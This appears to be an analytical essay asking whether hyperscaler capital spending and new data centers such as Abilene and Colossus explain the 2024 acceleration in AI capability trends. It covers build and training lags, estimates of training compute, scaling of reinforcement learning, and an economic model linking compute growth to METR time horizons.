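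The first two buildings went up quickly partly because the site already had enough electricity for both. Its 200-megawatt substation dated from 2022, and the site's owners enlarged it in 2024. The later buildings needed a much larger substation. According to building permits, Crusoe planned to finish buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026, but Cleanview reports that they still weren't running in June. If so, Epoch AI's May estimate is slightly too early. In its first winter the site also lost power or cooling several times and was offline for days.

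OpenAI used Abilene well before the site was complete, and had begun early training runs on the first racks by September 2025. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had trained its latest model, GPT-5.5, there. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), is dated April 23, which was 23 months after crews started clearing the land, 10 months after the first racks arrived and seven months after the first building was in full use. OpenAI did not specify which stages of training took place at Abilene. If only the later reinforcement learning did, these intervals are shorter than they would be for a model trained there from scratch. Oracle later said that OpenAI had also trained GPT-6 Astra at the site.

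### Waiting for electricity

Crusoe built its own gas plant because connecting to the grid could take longer than building the data center. Cleanview reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, had grown from two years to as many as seven. Ohio's largest utility stopped accepting connection requests.

On-site power can also be delayed. Buyers of the large turbines that utilities use were waiting up to seven years, so Crusoe ordered 29 smaller ones based on aircraft engines. The developer in Shackelford County ordered more than 670 piston engines. The New Mexico site will use fuel cells, but in March 2026 a state agency blocked a pipeline that would have supplied their gas. The Wisconsin site relies on the grid, and regulators had not approved its connection by October. It may therefore miss its planned start in the second half of 2027,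 according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

Building a power plant is also expensive. An empty data center with a power supply normally costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt, but Crusoe's chief executive put the company's own at $19.2 billion, including the gas plants. The extra money buys no additional chips, so a dollar of capex in 2026 may buy less computing than it did at a site with a grid connection.

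SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, disputes 2026 news reports that half of the data centers due in the United States that year were late or canceled. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers in North America would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented space changed by less than 5%. These small changes suggest that few delays surprised the firm, though they don't rule out delays it had already expected.

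### Faster and slower sites

Amazon built its Project Rainier campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at nearly the same time as the Abilene site. Elon Musk's xAI built two sites in Memphis, Tennessee, both using existing buildings.

| Site | Work began | First large block in use | Months | Size of that block, thousand H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | April 2024 | September 2024 | 4 | 100 |
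| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | 278 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 127 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | 300 |

xAI refitted a former Electrolux appliance factory for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the cost of that first block at $5.3 billion. A company with enough money and a suitable building could therefore get that much compute working in little more than four months, but few such buildings have the 139 megawatts of spare power that Colossus 1's computers needed.

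Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that Colossus 2 had 200 megawatts after six months. Satellite images from September 2025 show enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines weren't fully connected, so Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster to October. Bisnow also said the site might reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025. It had about half a gigawatt of IT power by April 2026 and did not get close to a full gigawatt until June.

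Reported build times for New Carlisle range from seven to 16 months, depending partly on the start date used. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 16 months from the start of land clearing in February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) counts from the start of construction in September 2024 and says that seven buildings were running seven months later. The gap also reflects Epoch AI's opening date, which it inferred from the roofs. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October 2025 that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running at the site, which was only part of the project. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Anthropic's Claude was running on a million such chips across three states.

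New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much power, so Cleanview treats it as the winner of a race. But Abilene's Nvidia chips do more work per watt. New Carlisle had only 2.7 times as much computing power that month (686,000 H100-equivalents to 255,000), and Abilene had overtaken it by September. Comparing megawatts between sites with different chips can give the wrong ranking of their computing power.

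The large sites also opened later than outside experts had expected. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that New Carlisle would reach one gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. New Carlisle reached that level about two months late. Colossus 2 was still well short in April, and Abilene had only about 0.9 gigawatts in September. Delays of two to four months are small for projects of this size but large compared with the few months between the possible dates of the 2024 acceleration.

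### From a payment to a released model

These cases make it possible to estimate how long a dollar takes to affect a released model. It depends on whether the dollar buys chips for a building that already has power or pays for a new site. The estimates below are in months:

| Stage | Chips, short case | Chips, long case | New site, short case | New site, long case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery or construction | 2 | 11 | 7 | 16 |
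| Commissioning | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Training | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Testing before release | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 27 | 11 | 34 |

Delivery times ranged from eight weeks in April 2024 to 11 months during the worst of the H100 shortage. Construction was faster at Colossus 2 than in Shackelford County, where work began in the summer of 2025 and the developer promised to hand over the first building in late 2026.

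Commissioning means installing the racks, connecting them and getting them to work together. This took about three months at Abilene's first building. At Colossus 1, working compute quadrupled in three weeks, so one month is possible. The five months in the last column is the time Epoch AI usually allows between a finished roof and a working data center.

The training times are assumptions, since labs rarely publish them. Two months would cover a short pretraining run, or reinforcement learning on an already pretrained model. Six months allows for both stages and some restarts. The longest testing time is based on GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released the following March. Labs have since become faster, but the one-month minimum is a guess.

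Two real cases give a rough check on the totals for new sites. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, ten months after work began on the old factory that houses Colossus 1, where it trained the model. That is a month less than the short case, because refitting the factory took only about four months. GPT-5.5 came 23 months after the first work at Abilene, well inside the range. In the long cases every stage goes slowly, which seldom happens, so their totals are better read as outer limits than as typical values.

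Applying the table to capex requires one more adjustment, because companies usually record spending on chips at about the time of delivery, after most of the waiting is over. Counted from payment, chips take four to 16 months to become working compute. Spending on a new site begins when the land is cleared, so the table's full total for a new site applies to the first dollars spent there. But Epoch AI estimates that $30 billion of the typical $44 billion per gigawatt of server power goes to computing hardware, which companies buy near the end. So even at a new site, about two-thirds of the spending follows the shorter timetable for chips.

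| Spending | Earliest effect on a released model | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips paid for in January 2024 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
| New site begun in January 2024 | December 2024 | November 2026 |
| Chips paid for in December 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| New site begun in December 2024 | November 2025 | October 2027 |

### Too late for the 2024 breaks

The line that Epoch AI fitted to its capabilities index bends on April 8, 2024. Even if every stage had gone as quickly as possible, chips paid for on January 1, 2024 would have arrived slightly too late to cause the bend. Late payments to suppliers could shift this timing by a month or two, but at Amazon, for example, spending had barely begun to rise by then.

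The spending is more likely to have contributed if the change came later than April. Epoch AI also fitted a bent line to METR's time horizons, and that line bends in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The April date may also be too early, because the fitting method tends to date sudden jumps before they happen. If the change came in September or October, chips paid for by May or June 2024 could have contributed in the short case, but most of the year's extra spending came later. New sites could not have contributed, because one begun in January 2024 could not have affected a model before December in the short case, or before November even at the pace of Colossus 1 and Grok 3.

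Stargate missed both dates. The first model OpenAI is known to have trained at Abilene came out two years after the April break and a year and a half after the October one. Colossus 1 was much faster but also late, and Grok 3 isn't among the models that set a record on Epoch AI's index.

### Could other compute have arrived sooner?

Defenders of the spending explanation can argue that total capex is the wrong measure of when AI spending rose, because hyperscalers bought many more AI chips in 2023 while cuts elsewhere kept their total spending flat. Given the lags between paying for chips and releasing a model that used them, a model released in April 2024 could have used chips that a company paid for between December 2022 and December 2023. A model released in October 2024 could have used chips paid for between June 2023 and June 2024.

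Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the quarter that ended in July 2023, which lies within the first range and overlaps with the second. Chips from that summer would have had about nine months to affect a model in April 2024, which is fairly quick, and about 15 months to affect one in October, which is ample. Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier, had also increased its capex sharply by late 2023. The timing rules out the 2024 surge in total capex as the cause of an April break and makes it an unlikely cause of an October one, but it does not rule out the AI hardware that companies bought in 2023.

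Labs can also rent chips that are already working, so they don't have to wait for delivery and commissioning. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take over all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by June. A lab that gets compute this way could train and test a model within three months in the short case. Companies can move chips between their own teams just as quickly, such as from advertising to a research lab. Either kind of transfer could have helped the models of 2024 without appearing in capex at the time.

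Labs may benefit from chips they don't have yet. If a lab knows a large delivery is coming next quarter, it can put most of its current machines into one training run instead of holding some back for customers. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

Renting and reassigning chips is a better explanation for a one-time jump than for a sustained faster pace. A lab that doubles its compute by taking over another company's machines gets a single increase, and to repeat it, the lab has to find another owner willing to give up machines. The index and the time horizon kept rising at the faster pace through 2025. If compute was the cause, the supply of chips had to keep growing. Spending in 2024 and 2025 came in time to add to that supply, though too late to have started the acceleration.

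## How much of the new compute went into frontier models

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the first building at Abilene could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and the completed campus could do it in three days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Capex can therefore multiply without a similar increase in training compute.

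### Total compute and the largest training runs

The world's AI compute grew fastest in 2023, before the surge in capital spending. Epoch AI's figure for the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, when the H100 arrived, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total computing power in operation grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

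Capex at the five largest hyperscalers grew 72% a year over much of this period, while AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year. The ratio suggests that each dollar of capex bought about 45% more AI compute every year. Better chips explain part of that increase, and AI's growing share of the budget probably explains much of the rest.

Training runs have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in large runs rose 4.2-fold a year, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6, and divides the growth into three parts:

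| Source of growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Faster hardware | 1.41-fold |
| More chips | 1.69-fold |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold |

The parts multiply to about 3.6 instead of 4.2 because Epoch AI lacks some details for many models. About a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer training runs, which need no extra hardware. Run length can't keep growing 1.53-fold a year for long, because a three-month run would become an 11-month run within three years.

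Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate to its whole period, so this estimate can't show whether growth in training compute sped up after 2023. Little other evidence suggests that it did. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the largest runs had grown 4.2-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have passed 10^26 operations in the spring of 2024 and reached about 1.5 × 10^27 by March 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that. They may not be the largest runs in the industry, so they don't disprove the trend, but they make faster growth hard to believe.

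The largest data centers don't point to a steeper trend either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, a little slower than the estimated growth in compute used for training runs.

### What the labs do with their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these estimates cover the compute each lab uses, including rented machines.

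A lab's compute grows faster than the world's when its share of the total rises. If a lab goes from 8% to 12% of a total that grows 2.6-fold, its own compute grows 3.9-fold. This can continue for several years while the frontier labs use a minority of the chips, but not indefinitely.

Anthropic's spending has grown especially fast. Josh You of Epoch AI reports that it spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.9 billion it spent in the first half of that year. The two 2026 figures may not cover the same costs, and the increase may partly reflect higher prices. If any lab's compute has recently started growing faster, it is most likely Anthropic's, but a speedup in mid-2026 would be too late to explain a change in 2024.

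Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, equal to 0.2% of the four hyperscalers' capex that year. More recently, Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was enough to pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations each, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour and run at 40% efficiency. Each run would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost $140 million.

Anthropic has published some figures on how it divides its research compute, but only for the week of July 13–20, 2026. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute that week, and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic defines AI-driven research as work in which AI, instead of people, is building the next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of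 AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking such numbers so that outsiders could judge how fast development is moving. Neither percentage shows how much compute went to final training runs.

The share of compute used for final training runs matters because a lab that raises it from 10% to 20% doubles the compute for those runs without buying more chips. But serving customers competes for the same compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for model output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and a lab short of capacity may have to choose between serving its users and training its next model.

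### A very large pretraining run that lost to o1

OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 at a very large scale and released it in February 2025. It scored five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published the pretraining losses of their models, which make the comparison more informative. A lower loss means that the model predicts text better before reinforcement learning (RL) begins. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI, with internal benchmarks added. The losses and AECI scores below come from 机器之心, and the ECI scores come from Epoch AI:

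| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), or "3.6" | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The two labs measure loss differently, so OpenAI's numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

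GPT-4.5 scored about nine points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, roughly the gain expected from ten times the compute at the rate Ho and colleagues measured in the LLaMA models. But o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, and o3 scored 18 points higher. OpenAI gained more from training models to reason and having them reason for longer than from a much larger pretraining run.

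GPT-5 fits the same pattern. It scored 150 in August 2025, 12 points above GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI judged at the time that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI figures, concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, but its ECI score was 21 points higher, at 158.7.

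Hyperscalers' capital spending more than doubled during those three years. OpenAI's share of the new compute produced little improvement in text prediction. Pretraining compute may still have grown, because a lab can reach the same loss by training a smaller model on more text, which takes more compute during training but less to run the model afterward.

The loss figures may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison. There was also little text that the models had definitely never seen. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the flat stretch is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Anthropic's three Sonnet models are better evidence because they show the same pattern in another lab's data over only eight months. Their loss didn't change while their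 ECI scores rose by 12 points.

### Smaller runs than outsiders had guessed

Kaplan's disclosure also undermines outside estimates of training compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that people generally overestimate the compute needed to train a Claude model and that many of the 2026 models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. The figure includes RL, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out, so labs aren't hiding a second large run behind a small pretraining run.

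In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, showed how an outsider can go wrong. Labs keep the size of their models secret, so Nesov works backward from prices. The price of a model's output and the lab's likely profit margin suggest what the model costs to run, and the running cost suggests how many parameters it uses for each piece of text, or token. A standard approximation then gives the training compute:

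training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Nesov's old and new assumptions about the Claude Opus 4 series give very different results:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute, operations | 3.0 × 10^26 | 0.7 × 10^26 |

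The number of tokens depends on the number of parameters, so an error in model size affects the estimate twice. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic's chips ran at 60–70% of their capacity and now thinks 40% is more likely. If the chips do less work per hour, a model has to be smaller to cost the same to run. That correction and a lower guess for tokens per parameter cut the estimate to a quarter of its earlier value.

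An error of that size also affects the estimated growth rate. If estimates of training compute are four times too high for the newest models but correct for models from three years earlier, the estimated annual growth factor will be about 1.6 times the true one. Epoch AI's 4.2-fold trend may have this problem to the extent that it relies on guesses about closed models.

However, Kaplan's statement covers "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so there may be important exceptions. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. Fable 5 held the ECI record in the summer of 2026. Kaplan's figure also excludes the three unreleased models in his charts. The strongest of those scored 186.3 on the AECI in November, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

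The compute total for one training run also leaves out the work that made the run possible, such as running failed experiments and generating synthetic data. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If so, the total for Opus 4.8's own training run may omit most of the compute that went into its abilities.

The disclosure may not apply to other companies either. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

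Kaplan attributes the small runs to better algorithms, which he says have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a run. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, also attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms. This weakens the idea that hyperscaler spending sped up progress through ever larger training runs. It does much less to weaken the idea that spending helped through experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

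### Why the boost from reinforcement learning should fade

If training compute didn't grow faster, progress must have sped up in 2024 for some other reason. A popular explanation is that labs had barely used RL on reasoning before then, so they could expand it very quickly without a matching increase in their total budget.

In this invented example, total training compute grows fourfold every year throughout:

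| Year | Total training compute | Share for RL | RL compute | Growth in RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | |
| 1 | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40-fold |
| 2 | 1,600 | 40% | 640 | 16-fold |
| 3 | 6,400 | 50% | 3,200 | 5-fold |
| 4 | 25,600 | 50% | 12,800 | 4-fold |

If every tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain in ability, as seems roughly true of pretraining, RL would contribute 1.6 of those gains in the first year, 1.2 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 0.6 in the fourth. Progress would speed up when the labs start expanding RL and slow once RL takes a large share of training, because RL compute could then grow only as fast as total training compute.

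This would explain how the trend could steepen in 2024, before most of the new data centers existed. It also implies that the ECI's growth should slow, for the same reason that some forecasters expected the time horizon to go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

The argument has two weak points. Reinforcement learning (RL) may not follow the same rule as pretraining, since labs are still finding better methods and better tasks to train on. Also, nobody outside the labs knows what share of training RL now takes, so forecasters can't date the slowdown firmly and can always push their predictions back.

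### No slowdown by the middle of 2026

The best ECI score rose just as fast in the second year of reasoning models as in the first:

| Period | Record at start and end | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5 (150.0) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) to Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The 90% interval for Fable 5's score is 159.3 to 165.8. Even at the bottom of that interval, the pace in the second period is 11 points a year, almost twice the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models. No model beat Fable 5 in the following eight weeks, but gaps of that length are common.

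OpenAI expanded RL on reasoning first, so its progress should also have slowed first. Its standard models went from 150.0 with GPT-5 to 161.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol in 11 months, or 12 points a year. That is slower than the 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, but still well above the old pace. Growth in the time horizon didn't slow, as METR's estimate of its doubling time barely changed between January and October 2026.

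The simple version of the prediction has therefore failed so far, but RL could still be fading if something else has replaced it. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.90 in the o3 era to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.237 for Fable 5.2.

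According to 机器之心, METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026, while the ECI had not sped up to the same extent. If RL had kept contributing as much as before, such a large improvement in pretraining should have made the ECI trend noticeably steeper, but it stayed about the same. Faster pretraining gains may have made up for slower gains from RL, or a lower loss may add little to benchmark scores. Outsiders can't tell which is right without figures for RL compute.

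The new growth in pretraining may not last. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be strong because of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't keep repeating.

Labs may also have expanded RL at different times. In a late-2026 comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. Since each lab's progress accelerated only once, Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same RL expansion, done later. The best score in the industry could then keep rising quickly after OpenAI's boost had faded, because Anthropic had taken the lead.

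The three Sonnet models make this harder to accept. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic gained 12 ECI points with no change in pretraining loss, so it was already gaining a lot from the later stages of training well before its trend changed. It may have expanded RL in two steps, with a much larger one in late 2025. In that case, Anthropic's slowdown would come about a year after OpenAI's, too late to appear in scores up to the summer of 2026.

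## How much faster progress extra compute should bring

A lab can use extra compute to train a larger AI model with its existing methods, or to run more experiments and find better methods. Whitfill and colleagues' November 2025 model covers both uses. It predicts how much faster the time horizon grows when compute grows faster, so it can also be used to calculate how much compute growth the measured acceleration would have required.

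### From compute to time horizon

Four quantities in the model change over time:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | 50% time horizon, in minutes |
| C | Training compute, in operations |
| E | Compute used for experiments, in operations |
| A | Quality of the methods, as a multiplier on training compute |

If A is 2, a lab gets as much from one operation as it would have got from two with the original methods. Researchers call A × C effective compute, and the model assumes that the time horizon depends on nothing else:

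Y = F(A × C)

The second equation describes how methods improve. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on research and economic growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise that rate, while past improvements lower it because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If E grows at a constant rate, these two effects balance when A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

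Now let γ be the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The horizon then grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A). If the lab always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, this becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so halving the growth of compute means going from 4-fold a year to 2-fold. That would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

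Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same methods gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute grows 4-fold a year, close to the seven months METR originally measured. The match is partly luck, since the 0.95 comes from a model that also counts researchers' labor, but it suggests that nearly half of the growth in time horizon comes from better methods.

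Experiments need so much compute because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Good ideas can also fail in small tests. Researchers needed larger models to find out that training models to reason worked, because trying it on a model as small as GPT-2 would probably have been a waste of time.

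### The evidence and the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues plotted OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, which they estimated partly from its tax filings, against the time horizons of its AI models. Both grew roughly exponentially at almost the same rate. This fits the model but doesn't show that one caused the other, because the growth rates of any two exponentially growing quantities have a constant ratio.

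Their comparison of Llama and Qwen models of different sizes is a better test, though only of the first equation. It shows that larger models trained with the same methods have longer time horizons, but not whether more experimental compute leads to better methods, which produces almost half of the model's effect. The measurements were also less careful than METR's usual ones, and the researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

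They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach that milestone later, so more of the growth happens after the slowdown. A version of the model with diminishing returns to compute fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better and gives longer delays.

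These forecasts already look too slow. If the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every seven months starting from GPT-5, it would not have reached a week until early 2028, more than a year after models were reportedly doing week-long tasks. The forecasting model would have predicted the earlier date only if compute had grown much faster than its old trend.

### Working backward from the faster doubling time

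If 4-fold yearly growth in compute goes with a seven-month doubling time, a doubling time of d months requires compute to grow by a factor of 4^(7/d) each year:

| Doubling time, months | Steepness relative to the old trend | Compute growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 4-fold |
| 5.4 | 1.3 | 6-fold |
| 4.3 | 1.6 | 9.6-fold |
| 3.6 | 1.9 | 15-fold |
| 2.9 | 2.4 | 28-fold |

METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. To sustain that pace for two years, a lab would need 92 times its starting compute, compared with 16 times at the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months.

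The 9.6-fold figure depends on the starting assumptions. METR later estimated the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 at 196 days instead of seven months, which lowers the required growth in compute to about 8-fold. If compute had grown only as fast as the time horizon, as it roughly did in the OpenAI data, 7-fold growth would be enough. Other assumptions raise the figure. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers' labor also contributes to better methods and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If staff growth stays the same, compute has to grow 11-fold. If methods improve at their usual rate however much compute a lab has, compute has to grow 21-fold.

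Measured growth is lower than all of these. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in large training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, with an upper bound of 4.6. Anthropic's compute spending has grown 4-fold a year, and if each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, its compute would have grown 5.6-fold a year. That would shorten the doubling time from 7 months to 5.6, which would account for about two-fifths of the measured steepening. This estimate is generous because it assumes that Anthropic's compute had previously grown only 4-fold a year and that research received a constant share of it.

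Changing how a lab divides its compute could temporarily close some of the gap. If a lab's total research compute grows 4-fold in a year and the share for final training runs rises from 10% to 20%, training compute grows 8-fold and experimental compute 3.6-fold. The model gives a doubling time of 5.8 months for that year, but the doubling time returns to seven months once the share stops rising.

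If the model is roughly right, most of the steepening must therefore come from something other than faster compute growth. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is the obvious candidate. The model also omits the compute used while answering, which labs increased greatly with reasoning models. Epoch AI observes that, more recently, models improved over about a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the most likely reason. Some of the measured steepening may also be an artifact of METR's tasks and of the slow year after GPT-4.

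### Three assumptions that may not hold

Whitfill and colleagues treat both growth rates as constant from 2019 to 2025 and infer that γ is constant too. The 2024 break undermines that inference. If growth in the time horizon sped up and growth in compute didn't, the relationship between them changed, and a ratio measured over the whole period averages the old relationship and the new one. The backward calculation assumes that the old relationship still holds. It works well for testing whether compute growth alone could have caused the acceleration, but it is a poor guide to what another tenfold increase would bring today.

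The model also assumes that a better method multiplies training compute by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that contradict this. Compared with an older design called an LSTM, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If today's methods also gain more at larger scales, extra training compute makes them more valuable without new research, and the line could steepen more than the model predicts. But none of those experiments used more than 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 training run.

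The most disputed assumption is that compute is the only input to better methods. Under this assumption, more labor never helps, so AI can't speed up its own development by doing researchers' work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when no substitution is possible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it in two ways and got opposite answers. Counting raw compute gave 2.58, which means labs could easily make up for scarce compute with more labor. Counting the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, so a lab with more compute may not be able to run more of them. The Whitfill model fits the second estimate.

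In a milder version, both inputs matter. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research compute then speeds up software progress by 37%, and doubling labor by 46%. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated that coding agents had already more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merged per day. Others at METR disagree with that analysis, which assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before.

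Whitfill has since worked on models that include this feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress could keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff if each one-unit gain on the ECI made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated that the increase per unit had been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and was rising. Feedback below the 15% threshold can still speed up progress. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

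This objection matters much more for 2026 than for 2024. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15–20%, because engineering is one of several inputs. AI tools were much weaker in early 2024, so they can't have changed the trend much that year. The backward calculation is therefore more reliable for the 2024 acceleration than for anything after late 2025.

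### Why a surge in compute bends the line slowly

If a lab doubles its compute once and then returns to its old growth rate, its time horizon ends up about 1.85 times as long as it would otherwise have been, a gain of roughly six months of progress. The time horizon then grows at the same rate as before, whereas sustained faster growth in compute would make it keep growing faster.

With a permanently higher growth rate, the two parts of the model respond at different speeds. Training compute acts on the next model directly. Experimental compute acts on the rate at which methods improve, and it takes time for the extra findings to accumulate. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months and ignore it in their forecasts. The following example assumes that compute growth rises from 4-fold to 9.6-fold a year, with λ/β at 0.95 and λ at 1:

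| Time since compute growth rose | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|
| Just before | 7.0 |
| Immediately after | 5.3 |
| 3 months | 4.9 |
| 6 months | 4.7 |
| 12 months | 4.4 |
| Eventually | 4.3 |

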